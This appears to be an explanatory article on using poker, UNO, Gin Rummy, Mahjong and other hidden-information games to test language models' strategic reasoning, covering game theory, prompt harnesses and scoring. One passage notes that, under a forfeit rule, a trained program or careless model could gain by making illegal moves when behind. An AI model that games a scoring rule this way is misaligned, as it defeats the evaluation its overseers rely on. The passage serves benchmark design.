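# Card and board games with hidden information as tests of strategic reasoning in language models

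## Hidden information and the games used to test it

In a hidden-information game, at least one player cannot see something that affects the outcome, such as another player's cards. Poker, UNO, Gin Rummy and Mahjong are hidden-information games, but chess and Go are not, because both players see the whole board. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play hidden-information games. A program describes the position in text, the model answers with a move, and the program applies the rules and keeps score. Hidden information matters outside games too. For example, a buyer does not know the lowest price a seller would take. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues give financial markets and military conflict as other examples in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

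### What a face-down card changes

In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the number of chess positions at about 10⁴³, but a player always knows which one is on the board. The task is to find the move that leads to the best position, and a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it.

Whether a raise in poker makes money depends on the opponent's cards, which the player cannot see. The opponent's bets are the best evidence about those cards, but what a bet means depends on which other hands this opponent would also have bet. The opponent is reading the player's bets in the same way. Sokota and colleagues make the general point that, under hidden information, the value of a decision depends partly on what the players would have done with cards they do not hold.

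Leduc Hold'em is a miniature poker game played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player receives one card. If a player holds a queen, the opponent may hold either king, either jack or the other queen. These five possibilities make up an information set, meaning all the true positions that look the same to the player who must move. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) defines an information set in poker as consisting of the player's own cards, the public cards and every action so far.

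A belief is a set of probabilities over what a player cannot see. Before any betting, the player with the queen can count the unseen cards and conclude that the opponent's card is a king with probability 40%, a jack with 40% and a queen with 20%. Suppose the opponent then raises, and does so with every king, half the queens and a quarter of the jacks. Multiplying each card's probability by how often the opponent raises with it gives 0.40 for a king, 0.10 for a queen and 0.10 for a jack. Dividing by their total, 0.60, gives a new belief of 67% king, 17% queen and 17% jack. If the public card is then a jack, the opponent could hold only the one remaining jack, and the belief becomes 73% king, 18% queen and 9% jack.

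In poker, a player's range is the set of hands they could hold given the actions so far, with the probability of each. The opponent's range in this example is only as accurate as the player's guess about how the opponent plays. If the opponent never raised with a jack, the same raise would have meant an 80% chance of a king.

A predictable player wins less. If a player raises only with kings, a sensible opponent folds to every raise, and the player wins almost nothing with them. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on one learning algorithm for both open and hidden-information games, states that players must avoid acting in ways that reveal their private information. They can do this by sometimes raising with a weak card and sometimes not raising with a strong one. A plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

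In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices, while one who picks each option with probability one third breaks even, on average, against anyone. If both players do the latter, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses than equilibrium play would, when each faces the opponent best able to beat it. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. With one point gained for a win and one lost for a defeat, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points a round. Equilibrium play would lose nothing on average, so this player's exploitability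 is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

An equilibrium strategy is defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win every round. Southey and colleagues call the Nash approach pessimistic because it guards against a perfect opponent, while real opponents have weaknesses that can be exploited for profit. A player can therefore be very hard to exploit and still win less from a weak opponent than a cruder player does. The protection also holds only in two-player games where one side wins exactly what the other loses. In a four-player game such as Mahjong, an equilibrium strategy can lose if the other players change theirs.

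### The rules

Southey and colleagues constructed Leduc Hold'em to keep the strategic elements of full-size poker in a game small enough to analyse. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives a private card. A round of betting follows, in which a player may fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's chips) or raise. One public card then comes face up, and a second round of betting follows. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets per round. If nobody folds, the players show their cards. A card that pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card does. The opponent's card is the main hidden thing, and after a fold it stays hidden, so the player who gave up never learns whether the raise was a bluff. The decision is whether to put in more chips with a hand that may be behind. According to *How Far Are LLMs from Professional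 Poker Players?* (2026), the public card adds most of the strategic depth, because players must revise their view of the opponent's range and plan across both rounds. Details vary between studies. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes a version with forced bets of one and two chips in place of the equal payments, so chip totals from different papers do not always compare. (Kuhn poker, a still smaller game, has a single betting round and no public card.)

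Heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em is the full-size game for two players, which is what "heads-up" means. The hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the larger big blind. Each player receives two private cards from a 52-card deck. Five community cards are then dealt face up in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage, and the best five-card hand from a player's two private cards and the five community cards wins. Players can't see their opponent's cards or the community cards still to come. "No-limit" means that a player may raise by any amount from a set minimum up to all their chips, so players mainly have to decide how much to bet as well as whether to bet. In the limit version, raises are a fixed size and their number is capped.

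UNO uses a 108-card deck in four colours, with numbered cards, action cards that make the next player skip a turn or draw, and eight wild cards that let the player name the next colour. Each player starts with seven cards and tries to get rid of them all. On each turn a player plays a card that matches the top of the discard pile by colour, number or symbol, or draws one if nothing matches. The other hands and the order of the draw pile are hidden. Everyone can see the discards and how many cards each player has left, and a draw reveals that the player had no match. The main decision is which matching card to play, including when to use a wild card and which colour to name.

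In Gin Rummy, two players try to arrange their cards into melds, which are three or more cards of the same rank or in sequence in the same suit. A player's deadwood is the total value of the cards left over. Each turn, a player takes either the top discard or an unknown card from the stock, then discards one. A player with deadwood of 10 or less may knock, which ends the hand. The opponent can then add loose cards to the knocker's melds, and the two compare deadwood. If the knocker's is lower, the knocker scores the difference. Otherwise, the opponent scores the difference plus a 25-point bonus for the undercut. Most of the opponent's hand is hidden, but a player sees each card the opponent takes from the discard pile and can use it to guess what the opponent is collecting. A player has to decide what is safe to discard and whether to knock early for a few points or wait for more.

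Riichi Mahjong, the Japanese form of the game, has four players and 136 tiles, with four copies each of 34 kinds, in three suits plus the honour tiles. A player holds 13 tiles and on each turn draws one and discards one. The aim is to make a hand of four groups and a pair. A group is three or four identical tiles, or a run of three in one suit. Players may claim a discard to complete a group, but must then expose that group to the table. A player with a fully concealed hand that needs only one more tile may declare riichi, which raises the value of a win but alerts the other players. The other three hands and the undrawn tiles are hidden, while the discards, claimed groups and riichi declarations are public. The main decision on nearly every turn is which tile to discard. The discard that brings a player closest to winning may complete an opponent's hand, in which case the discarder loses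 points to the winner.

The same studies also use the card games Dou Dizhu and Guandan. In Dou Dizhu, or Fight the Landlord, one player with three extra cards plays against two cooperating farmers, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Players get rid of cards by beating the previous combination with a higher one of the same type, or with a special set that beats other types. Guandan is similar, but two pairs play with two decks over many rounds.

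### How large the games are

*RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019) provides a standard way to compare these games. It presents an open-source toolkit of card-game environments and simple computer players, which many language-model studies use. For each game, it estimates the number of information sets, which measures how many different situations a player can face, and the average number of true positions in each set, which measures how much is hidden. RLCard's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, adds a figure for Gin Rummy. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) recorded the length of games and the number of legal actions while collecting training data for language models. The table combines these figures. A step is one action by any player.

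| Game | Information sets | Average size | Steps per game | Legal actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 10² | 10² | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Limit Texas Hold'em | 10¹⁴ | 10³ | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| No-limit Texas Hold'em | 10¹⁶² | 10³ | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| UNO | 10¹⁶³ | 10¹⁰ | 42.3 | 3.1 |
| Gin Rummy | 10⁵² | – | 52.1 | 6.2 |
| Dou Dizhu | 10⁵³ to 10⁸³ | 10²³ | 37.3 | 10.1 |
| Guandan | – | – | 311.3 | 48.7 |
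| Riichi Mahjong | 10¹²¹ | 10⁴⁸ | 656.9 | 8.8 |

A game can have a high value in one size column and a low value in the other. No-limit Texas Hold'em has an enormous number of information sets, but each is small because there are only 1,326 possible two-card hands. In Mahjong both numbers are huge. Sokota and colleagues explain that the most successful earlier methods for specialised programs need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which made them practical for Texas Hold'em but not for games that hide much more.

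These are rough estimates. The average size for Leduc looks too high, because a player who has seen one card faces five possible opponent cards, or twenty combinations if the coming public card also counts. The Mahjong figure is not specific to the Riichi rules, and Li and colleagues use the same one for the international rules. The no-limit count covers every possible bet size, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their models only five actions (fold, check or call, raise half the pot, raise the pot, or bet everything), which makes the game much smaller. UNO has the most information sets in the table, but its players have only about three legal actions at a time, so a large count is poor evidence that any single decision is hard.

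The step counts are also not directly comparable. The 657 steps in Riichi Mahjong cover a whole match of several hands between expert human players, or about 164 per player. The 3.6 steps in Leduc cover one hand, and Wang and colleagues collected their poker hands by playing a trained program against one that moved at random. Random players often fold, which ends a hand early. The gap is still real, since a Leduc player makes about two decisions before the hand ends, while a Mahjong player has to keep track of a growing record of discards.

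### The programs that already play them

In many studies, the language model plays against a program. The RLCard toolkit supplies players that move at random and players that follow hand-written rules, and *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) uses both as baselines in its experiments. The main alternative is OpenSpiel, a broader collection of games from Google DeepMind. Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025) used it to build the tests in *Game Reasoning Arena*.

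The most important method for poker is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. The program plays against itself many times. At each information set it asks how much better it would have done with each action it could have taken, and adds the answer to a running total, that action's regret. "Counterfactual" refers to the weighting: each situation counts according to how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to produce it, as though the player had steered towards it on purpose. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret:

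probability of action *a* = max(regret of *a*, 0) ÷ the sum of all the positive regrets

If raising has a total regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the program next raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. When no action has positive regret, it chooses each action with equal probability. In two-player poker, the average of the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium. A program that computes play close to a Nash equilibrium, by this or another method, is called a solver.

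CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every update, so an action that looked bad early on can return quickly. It also gives later strategies more weight in the average. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, reported that CFR+ typically ran at least ten times faster than earlier methods. In theory, ordinary CFR needs about four times as many rounds to halve the remaining error. In practice, CFR+ needs about twice as many, according to the rates in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

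Four other programs appear later. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that learns by trial and error to predict the reward from each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. NFSP (neural fictitious self-play) learns good replies to its opponents while also learning an average of its own past play, which moves it towards equilibrium. DouZero learned Dou Dizhu entirely by playing against itself. Mortal is a strong open-source program for Riichi Mahjong.

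The methods differ a good deal in strength. When Zha and colleagues had three of them play Leduc against each other, CFR beat NFSP by an average of 0.08 a game and DQN by 1.25. The DQN player had trained against random opponents, who often fold, and had learned to raise or call at almost every decision.

Specialised programs reached expert or superhuman play in poker and Mahjong before researchers began testing language models on these games. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, leaving only a tiny amount of exploitability. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls the resulting program Cepheus and describes limit hold'em as the largest hidden-information game played by humans that anyone had solved. Programs soon beat people at no-limit hold'em too, though without fully solving the game. *Solving Imperfect-Information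 Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that DeepStack defeated professionals using a blend of CFR and CFR+, and the *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) reports that Libratus beat four top players in 2017. In 2019 Pluribus achieved superhuman play at a six-player table. In Mahjong, Wang and colleagues credit Suphx as the first program to beat most top human players, and report that LuckJ, from the Chinese company Tencent, later surpassed all human players and other programs on the online platform Tenhou. The developers of both kept the trained networks private, which helps explain why language-model tests use Mortal as the opponent.

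Each of these programs plays one game, or one family of games, after training or computation for that purpose. DouZero has separate networks for the landlord and each farmer. A general-purpose language model may receive only a page of rules and the current position, so it is expected to lose to a solver. Testing how much of the game it can work out from the description is more informative than testing whether it wins.

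### Board games with hidden pieces

Board games can hide information too. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the enemy flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece in battle. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and top human players stayed ahead of computers until 2025, when Ataraxos, a program built by Sokota and colleagues, beat the most decorated player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Stratego and found that models of the GPT-4o generation, now well out of date, often failed to revise their beliefs about hidden pieces when new information came in. More recently, in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 39 models play Dark Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of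 a board with a chain of stones and discovers an opponent's stone only by trying to play on the same cell.

Most of this work uses card and tile games. Li and colleagues' test suite has eight games. The three with hidden information are Texas Hold'em, Dou Dizhu and Mahjong, and the other five are board games with no hidden information. Convenience is probably one reason. RLCard provides card games with the rules and opponents already written, and a hand of Leduc takes only a few moves, while a game of Stratego in Tang and colleagues' tests took about 1,270 rounds of interaction.

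## How a position becomes a prompt and a reply becomes a move

A harness is the program that connects a language model to a game. On each turn, it takes the position from the game engine, writes it out as a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, finds the move in the reply, checks that the move is legal and passes it back to the engine. The harness can handle some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do, or introduce errors unrelated to how well the model plays.

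### One turn of Leduc Hold'em

RLCard's `step` function takes one player's action and moves the game on. Zha and colleagues point out that the action leads to the next player's view of the game, so a player who raises does not see a new position of their own until the opponent has acted. The harness therefore has to keep the two views apart, so that the prompt shows the model its own card and not the opponent's.

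Wang and colleagues wrote a template for each of their eight games, which is a fixed text with gaps for the harness to fill. Each template has the rules, the current state and instructions for the reply. The one for Leduc has seven short rules, the four possible actions (fold, call, raise and check) and nine gaps. Take the example from the previous section, in which a player with a queen faces a raise in the first betting round. If the forced bets are one and two chips and the opponent acted first, the harness could fill the gaps like this:

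| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Round number | 1 |
| Position | second to act |
| Hand | queen |
| Public card | none yet |
| Own chips in the pot | 2 |
| All chips in the pot | 6 |
| Raises so far | 1 |
| Actions so far | opponent raised |
| Legal actions | call, raise, fold |

The prompt ends with instructions to reply in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. To raise again, the model answers:

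`{"action": "raise"}`

The parser, the part of the harness that reads replies, takes the word after "action", which is "raise". The harness checks that "raise" is a legal action and passes it to the engine, which moves four more of the model's chips into the pot, two to match the opponent and two for the raise. The raise is the second bet of the round, the most allowed, so the opponent can now only call or fold.

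The rules in this prompt do not quite match the engine. According to the prompt, each player puts one chip into the pot at the start, as in Southey and colleagues' original game. RLCard's written rules have one player, chosen at random, pay one chip and the other pay two. (RLCard's own pages disagree about this. An example hand on Zha and colleagues' project page shows one chip against three after an opening raise, which fits equal payments.)

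If Wang and colleagues ran the version with unequal bets, their prompt described equal opening bets but their models played with unequal ones. In the example, the player has to add two chips to a pot of six, so a call breaks even with a 25% chance of winning, ignoring later bets. With equal opening bets, the pot would hold four chips and the player would need a 33% chance. The chip counts come from the engine, so a model that uses them gets the right answer, while one that works out the pot from the prompt's rules does not. Under those rules, the first player owes nothing and should be able to check, but the engine's list of actions has "call" instead. The raise sizes, bet limit and hand rankings in the prompt match the engine's. The prompt leaves out ties, which occur whenever both players hold the same rank.

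A model trained on thousands of RLCard hands has probably learned the real rule from them. The error matters more for a model playing zero-shot, which relies on the prompt alone, without training on the game or worked examples.

### What the UNO, Gin Rummy and Mahjong prompts contain

Wang and colleagues' templates for the other games follow the same plan, but some leave the player more to work out than others. The UNO template has eight gaps, the Gin Rummy template has nine and the Riichi Mahjong template has 36. The table groups the main gaps.

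| | UNO | Gin Rummy | Riichi Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hand | Cards | Cards | Tiles, last tile drawn, bonus tiles held |
| On the table | Top discard, all cards played | Top discard, rest of the discard pile | Discards, exposed groups, bonus-tile indicators, tiles seen |
| Opponents' hands | Number of cards | Cards the opponent is known to hold | Riichi declarations, latest discards from the hand |
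| Draw pile | – | Number of cards left | Number of tiles left |
| Past actions | Full list | Full list | No single list |
| Calculated for the player | – | – | Distance from a ready hand, winning tiles, current rank, whether riichi is possible |
| Legal actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each prompt is complete, so the model does not have to remember earlier turns. At a real table, an UNO player must have watched the discards to know how many red cards are left, but the UNO template lists them all. The model still has to draw its own conclusions. For example, if the opponent drew a card when the top discard was a green five, they had no green card and no five at that moment. The history of actions includes the draw, but no field contains that inference.

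In Gin Rummy, the prompt turns part of the history into a belief about the opponent's hand by listing the cards that the opponent has taken from the discard pile and still holds. Without this list, a player would have to go through as many as fifty steps, noting each card the opponent picked up and crossing off any they have discarded since. Suppose there are two known cards, 12 cards in the discard pile and ten in the player's own hand. That leaves 28 unseen cards, eight in the opponent's hand and 20 in the stock. Any particular unseen card is then in the opponent's hand with a probability of 8 in 28, or 29%, before the player considers anything else. The prompt supplies the two known cards, but the model has to work out the 29% itself. It also has to realise that an opponent who took the seven and eight of hearts may want the six or the nine.

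The Mahjong template gives the player the most help. One field states the hand's *shanten*, the number of tiles by which it falls short of being ready, meaning one tile from winning. Finding this number requires trying different ways of splitting the tiles into groups and a pair. Another field lists the tiles that would complete a ready hand, and a third covers the tiles the player has already seen. For example, if a ready hand wins with a three or a six of one suit, eight tiles can complete it. If the player has seen three of those and 75 tiles remain unseen in all, the next draw wins with a probability of 5 in 75, or about 7%. The template removes the search for winning tiles and most of the counting, leaving only simple arithmetic.

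The prompt gives the current hand's shanten figure, but the model must still work out which discards would preserve it, how dangerous each discard is, and how many points the hand is worth. Many of the labels are Japanese terms that the rules never explain, such as *bakaze* for the prevailing wind and *furiten* for a restriction that stops a player from winning on other players' discards. The rules also do not mention that a winning hand needs at least one scoring pattern. A player who claims discards freely can therefore complete a hand but be unable to win with it. The prompt suits a model that already knows Mahjong or will train on many examples better than one that must learn the game from the prompt alone.

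The description of a position is also long, at about 1,310 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to *Text Is the Bottleneck* (Xu, 2026), which repeated the Mahjong experiment with much smaller models. Each player makes about 169 decisions in a match, so a model reads over 220,000 tokens to play one.

### Separating the rules from the position

Wang and colleagues put everything into one block of text. In BotzoneBench, Li and colleagues split it into a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt stays the same throughout the game and contains the rules, the notation for cards and moves, and the reply format. The user prompt changes every turn and contains the player's role, the current state, the public actions so far and, for most games, the valid moves.

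In Dou Dizhu, for example, the system prompt explains the 13 types of combination. The user prompt for one of the two farmers identifies the landlord and the teammate by seat, and gives the hand, the last play to beat, the recent moves and the number of cards each other player holds. It also lists how many cards of each rank the player has not yet seen. The harness computes these counts perfectly on every turn, a task that human players call card counting and that many of them find hard during a game.

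Li and colleagues say that they provide this information without hints on strategy, leaving the reasoning to the model. Their prompts mostly avoid such hints, with some exceptions. The Dou Dizhu prompt includes reminders that farmers should cooperate and that they may pass even when they hold a playable card. The prompt for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, includes a short list of general strategies.

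In the system prompt, Li and colleagues also instruct the model to evaluate a few promising moves briefly and give a reason for its choice before answering. They did not compare this layout with others. They describe the amount of rule detail, the use of strategic advice and the format of the game state as open questions, and note that a prompt's effect is difficult to separate from a model's ability. A BotzoneBench score therefore applies to a model with one particular prompt.

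### What a legal-action list takes away

A model given a list of legal actions does not need to know the rules in detail or find the moves they allow. Finding those moves is a large task in Dou Dizhu. Zha and colleagues put the number of possible plays at around 10⁴, and a player has to spot pairs, sequences and triplets with attached cards, then work out which of them beat the last play. In Wang and colleagues' data, the list reduced this to an average of ten options, from which the model still had to choose the best.

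The list of legal moves can also contain the results of calculations. In Gin Rummy, "knock" appears only if the player's deadwood after the discard is 10 or less, and "gin" only if all the cards fit into melds. A model that has never added up its deadwood can therefore knock at the first opportunity by looking for the word. In Mahjong, the option to declare riichi appears only when the hand is one tile from winning, and the option to win only when the hand is complete and meets the scoring requirement. The list thus makes up for the gap in the rules at the moment of winning, but it does not help a player who claimed the wrong tile earlier in the game.

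Sometimes the list of legal actions has only one entry. Wang and colleagues trained their models on the winner's decisions and dropped those with a single legal action. In 50,000 games of UNO, with about 21 steps per player, the winners must have made roughly 1.06 million moves, and 410,000 remained after this filter. For Gin Rummy, 1.28 million remained out of about 1.3 million. An UNO player therefore probably has no choice on around 60% of turns. A model can get all of these turns right by copying the only legal move, so the share of good moves in UNO would greatly overstate its skill.

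No-limit poker allows too many bet sizes for a short list of legal moves. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play heads-up hold'em against a strong commercial poker program. Each model received a text account of the hand and was asked for an action, the amount of any bet or raise, and its reasoning. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and each player started every hand with 20,000. If the opponent opens by raising to 300, which is 200 more than the big blind, the model may raise to any whole number of chips from 500 to 20,000, a choice of 19,501 amounts. It has to work out the minimum, keep track of the pot and choose a size that suits its hand. Its reply can also be ambiguous, because "raise 600" could mean raising by 600 or to 600.

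Wang and colleagues' version of the same game offers five actions with labels such as "raise half the pot", so the model doesn't have to calculate the amount and cannot bet ten times too much by adding a zero. It also cannot make a small bet or bet twice the pot. Results from this version therefore provide little evidence about bet sizing.

Neither format reveals when a model misreads its own cards. Provost and colleagues tested 14 language models and examined the reasoning of the best performer, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting. It misread its own cards about 2% of the time. It mostly mistook two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits, or the reverse, usually at the start of the hand, and the mistake then affected later decisions. They saw such errors in every model. Folding, calling and raising are legal whatever the suits are, so a legality check would miss these errors.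 Researchers can find them only if the model writes down its reasoning and someone compares it with the cards.

### Reading the reply

Parsers differ in how strict they are. Wang and colleagues' format has one label, "action", and its value must come from the list. CAMEL-AI, an open-source framework for building systems out of language models, also connects models to RLCard, but its default parser searches the reply for an action tag and takes the text that follows, so the model can write anything before the tag. An even looser parser might search the whole reply for the last legal move. This recovers moves from many badly formatted replies, but it can also pick up a move that the model mentioned only to reject.

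The instructions in a prompt can conflict. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues give a sample prompt for Kuhn poker in which the model holds a jack and may check, numbered 0, or bet, numbered 1. The model is instructed to reply only with 0 or 1, and a few lines later to reply only in a JSON format with fields for reasoning and action. It cannot do both. The harness uses pattern matching to handle inconsistent replies, so it may accept a bare "1" that a strict JSON parser would reject. The betting history is also inconsistent with the model's position. The model is Player 0, who acts first in OpenSpiel's version of Kuhn poker, but the history shows a single check, after which it would be Player 1's turn.

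The order of the fields in a reply matters because a language model writes from left to right. In Cipolina-Kun and colleagues' format, the reasoning comes first, so it can influence the action. If the action came first, the reasoning could only justify a choice already made. Wang and colleagues' format has no field for reasoning. This makes little difference to models that reason at length before they begin their answer, but other models have to pick a card straight away. Xu turned off this preliminary reasoning and limited replies to 32 tokens, which is enough for a Mahjong move but little else. When a model does better in one study than in another, part of the gap may come from how much it could write before choosing a move.

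The order and labels of the options could also affect play. In the Kuhn poker prompt, a model that habitually picks the first option would always check when choosing between checking and betting, and so would look cautious, while a model that favoured the number 1 would look like a bluffer. A researcher could distinguish these habits from strategy by shuffling the list or swapping the numbers and seeing whether the model still makes the same move. A simpler precaution is to record how well a player would do by always choosing the first legal action, as Xu did for Mahjong.

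In OpenSpiel, the same action number can mean different things in different positions. In Kuhn poker, for example, action 0 is a check if nobody has bet and a fold if the opponent has. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues therefore label each number with its meaning in the current position. Without these labels, a model that had learned to treat 0 as a safe choice would fold to every bet.

### Retries, time limits, forfeits and random moves

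A harness also needs a policy for replies that contain no legal move, and this policy can matter more than how often such replies occur. If a model gives an unusable reply on 2% of its turns, roughly one hand in 28 is affected in Leduc, where a player makes about two decisions a hand. In Riichi Mahjong, where each player makes about 164 decisions a match, 96% of matches will contain at least one unusable reply. If the harness counts each one as an immediate loss, the model's Mahjong score will be close to zero however well it plays. If the harness substitutes a random legal move, the model makes about three random moves a match and may still rank in the middle.

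*Retries* are the most generous policy. In BotzoneBench, the prompts for several games have a slot for telling the model that its previous reply was invalid, in some cases with that reply attached. The model then tries the same position again. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure strategy, but the final score will not show how many attempts the model needed.

*Time limits* mainly affect models that reason for a long time. Li and colleagues allow 300 seconds per decision and treat a timeout as an error. They left out the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B because its reasoning in the late stages of Mahjong often ran to tens of thousands of tokens and regularly exceeded the limit. The slowest model in Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or about 7.6 minutes a hand. Five minutes per decision might well have been enough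 for it in poker, but with a one-minute limit it could have lost many hands to timeouts.

Li and colleagues replay a game after a technical failure such as a timeout, and discard it if the second attempt also fails to finish. This keeps network problems from counting against a model, but it may also remove the games in which the model struggled most, since long and complicated positions are the most likely to cause a timeout. DeepSeek-3.2, for example, finished 59 of its 64 Mahjong games against the second level of opponents, with 14 wins, 15 draws and 30 losses. Leaving out draws, as Li and colleagues do, it won 32% of these games. Counting the five missing games as losses would lower the figure to 29%. The effect is small here, but it always favours the model with more missing games.

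A *forfeit* for an illegal move can be more lenient than the penalty for losing a hand. In PettingZoo's *Leduc Hold'em*, which adapts RLCard's version for a library of multi-player games, an illegal move ends the game, and the player who made it scores −1 while the opponent scores 0. After a normal hand, the loser's score is minus half the chips they put in. With forced bets of one and two chips, a player who has put in ten chips and faces a final raise loses 5 points by folding, 7 by calling and losing, and only 1 by making an illegal move. A program that trains under this rule could learn to make illegal moves whenever it is behind in a large pot, and a careless language model would lose less by answering nonsense than by playing on. The rule also takes the winnings away from an opponent who was about to collect them.

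Replacing an unusable reply with a *random legal move* keeps the game going. According to Xu, Wang and colleagues' Mahjong code does this. How much a random move hurts the player depends on the game. An UNO player usually has at most two or three reasonable cards, so a random choice will often be fine. Guandan has almost 49 legal actions on average, and most of them break up combinations that the player needs. In poker, a random move might fold the best possible hand. A study that uses this policy should report how often it happened, because the score partly reflects random moves rather than the model's choices.

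### How often models give a legal move

Xu's Mahjong experiment separates the ability to answer in the right format from the ability to choose a good move. It used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, both very small by current standards. Before any training on the game, the smaller model never produced a valid JSON action, even when Xu raised the limit to 512 tokens. The larger one did produce valid JSON, but its choices matched those of expert human players in only 13.1% of decisions. Always picking the first legal action matched 14.4%, and picking at random would match at least about 11%, since there were almost nine legal actions on average. By this measure, the larger model showed no skill at choosing which tile to discard before it was trained on the game.

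Training on 100,000 decisions solved the format problem for Xu's models. They answered all 74,535 queries across their matches with a legal move in valid JSON, so the harness never had to make a random move for them, and any weaknesses in their play came from the moves they chose.

Li and colleagues report that all eight of their models consistently followed the rules and the format, including the smallest, a Qwen3 model that they list with 7 billion parameters in one place and 8 billion in another. They give no error rate, and because the models could retry, some of the correct replies may have been second attempts. Still, the result fits with Xu's, suggesting that a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters can usually pick an entry from a list and copy it correctly, and a model of 2 billion can at least produce the format. Legality is therefore a weak test for today's much larger models, but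 it remains useful for small models and for games in which the model has to come up with the move itself.

The harness can also fail. Xu's first measurement of playing strength gave an average placement of 50.0 in a four-player game because of a bug in the code that read the results. An error that shifted the average from 3.0 to 2.8 would have been harder to notice. Wang and colleagues' public release of their Mahjong code also lacked the part that extracts the position from the engine and the part that lets a language model play, so Xu had to rebuild both. In Xu's checks, the rebuilt code produced 654.6 decisions per match, compared with 656.9 in the original. A player that chose legal moves at random finished close to last, with an average placement of 3.90. When Mortal played 32 games against copies of itself, it came first, second, third and fourth eight times each.

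## Scoring: opponents, luck and the number of games

A model that wins 60% of its games may be strong, or it may have faced weak opponents. If it played only twenty games, it may have been dealt good cards. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know who the opponents were and how much luck could have affected the result over the number of games played.

### What each kind of opponent measures

The weakest opponent picks legal moves at random. Beating it shows only that a model has some idea of the game, because random play can be very poor. In poker, it can lose more than folding at every opportunity. Poker results are usually given in bb/100, the number of big blinds won or lost per hundred hands. Against the solver used by Provost and colleagues, a random player lost 285 bb/100, while a player that folded whenever it could lost only 65. GPT-4 lost 136, less than half as much as the random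 player but about twice as much as the one that folded.

A bot that follows hand-written rules may play sensibly in common positions, but it repeats its mistakes. If a bot folds to every large bet, a model that often bets big will score well against it even if the model chooses its bluffs poorly. Testing against several bots of similar strength but different design reduces this problem.

In two-player poker, no opponent can win more than a tiny amount from a near-equilibrium solver in the long run, so a model's score against one measures how much the model gives away. However, the score misses some mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing an action that loses chips even against perfect play and choosing sound actions in the wrong proportions. Their solver does not adapt to its opponent, so only the first kind of mistake lowers a model's score. Similarly, always choosing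 rock in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing on average against equilibrium play, although it is highly exploitable. A model's exploitability could therefore be much larger than its loss to a solver.

### Ratings from games between models

Models can also play each other, as they do on Game Arena, a public platform for such contests. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the final rankings would come from over a hundred matches between each pair of models. The platform began with chess, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of heads-up no-limit hold'em.

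Game Arena turns the results into Elo-type ratings, which many chess organisations also use. The ratings predict the chance that one player beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player is expected to score 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the results, counting a draw as half a win.

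Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. In the poker ratings that Plomecka and colleagues published for 28 models, the lowest-rated model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is set at 0. The next lowest has 187 and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, has 439. Without Gemini 3.5 Flash, the next model would be set at 0 and the other ratings would fall by about 187 points, although no model's play had changed. GPT-6 Astra's rating implies that it should win about 54% of its 100-hand matches against GPT-5.5, which has 412, but it doesn't show how either would do against a professional or a solver. For their overall ranking across ten games, Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale steady between releases by fixing the average rating of 15 models that did not change.

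That solves the problem of the moving zero, but the mix of opponents can still affect the ratings. Elo assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, so it cannot represent three models that beat each other in a circle. Near-duplicate players can also distort Elo ratings, according to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). If model A does unusually well against model B, adding five near-copies of B gives A more easy wins and raises its rating.

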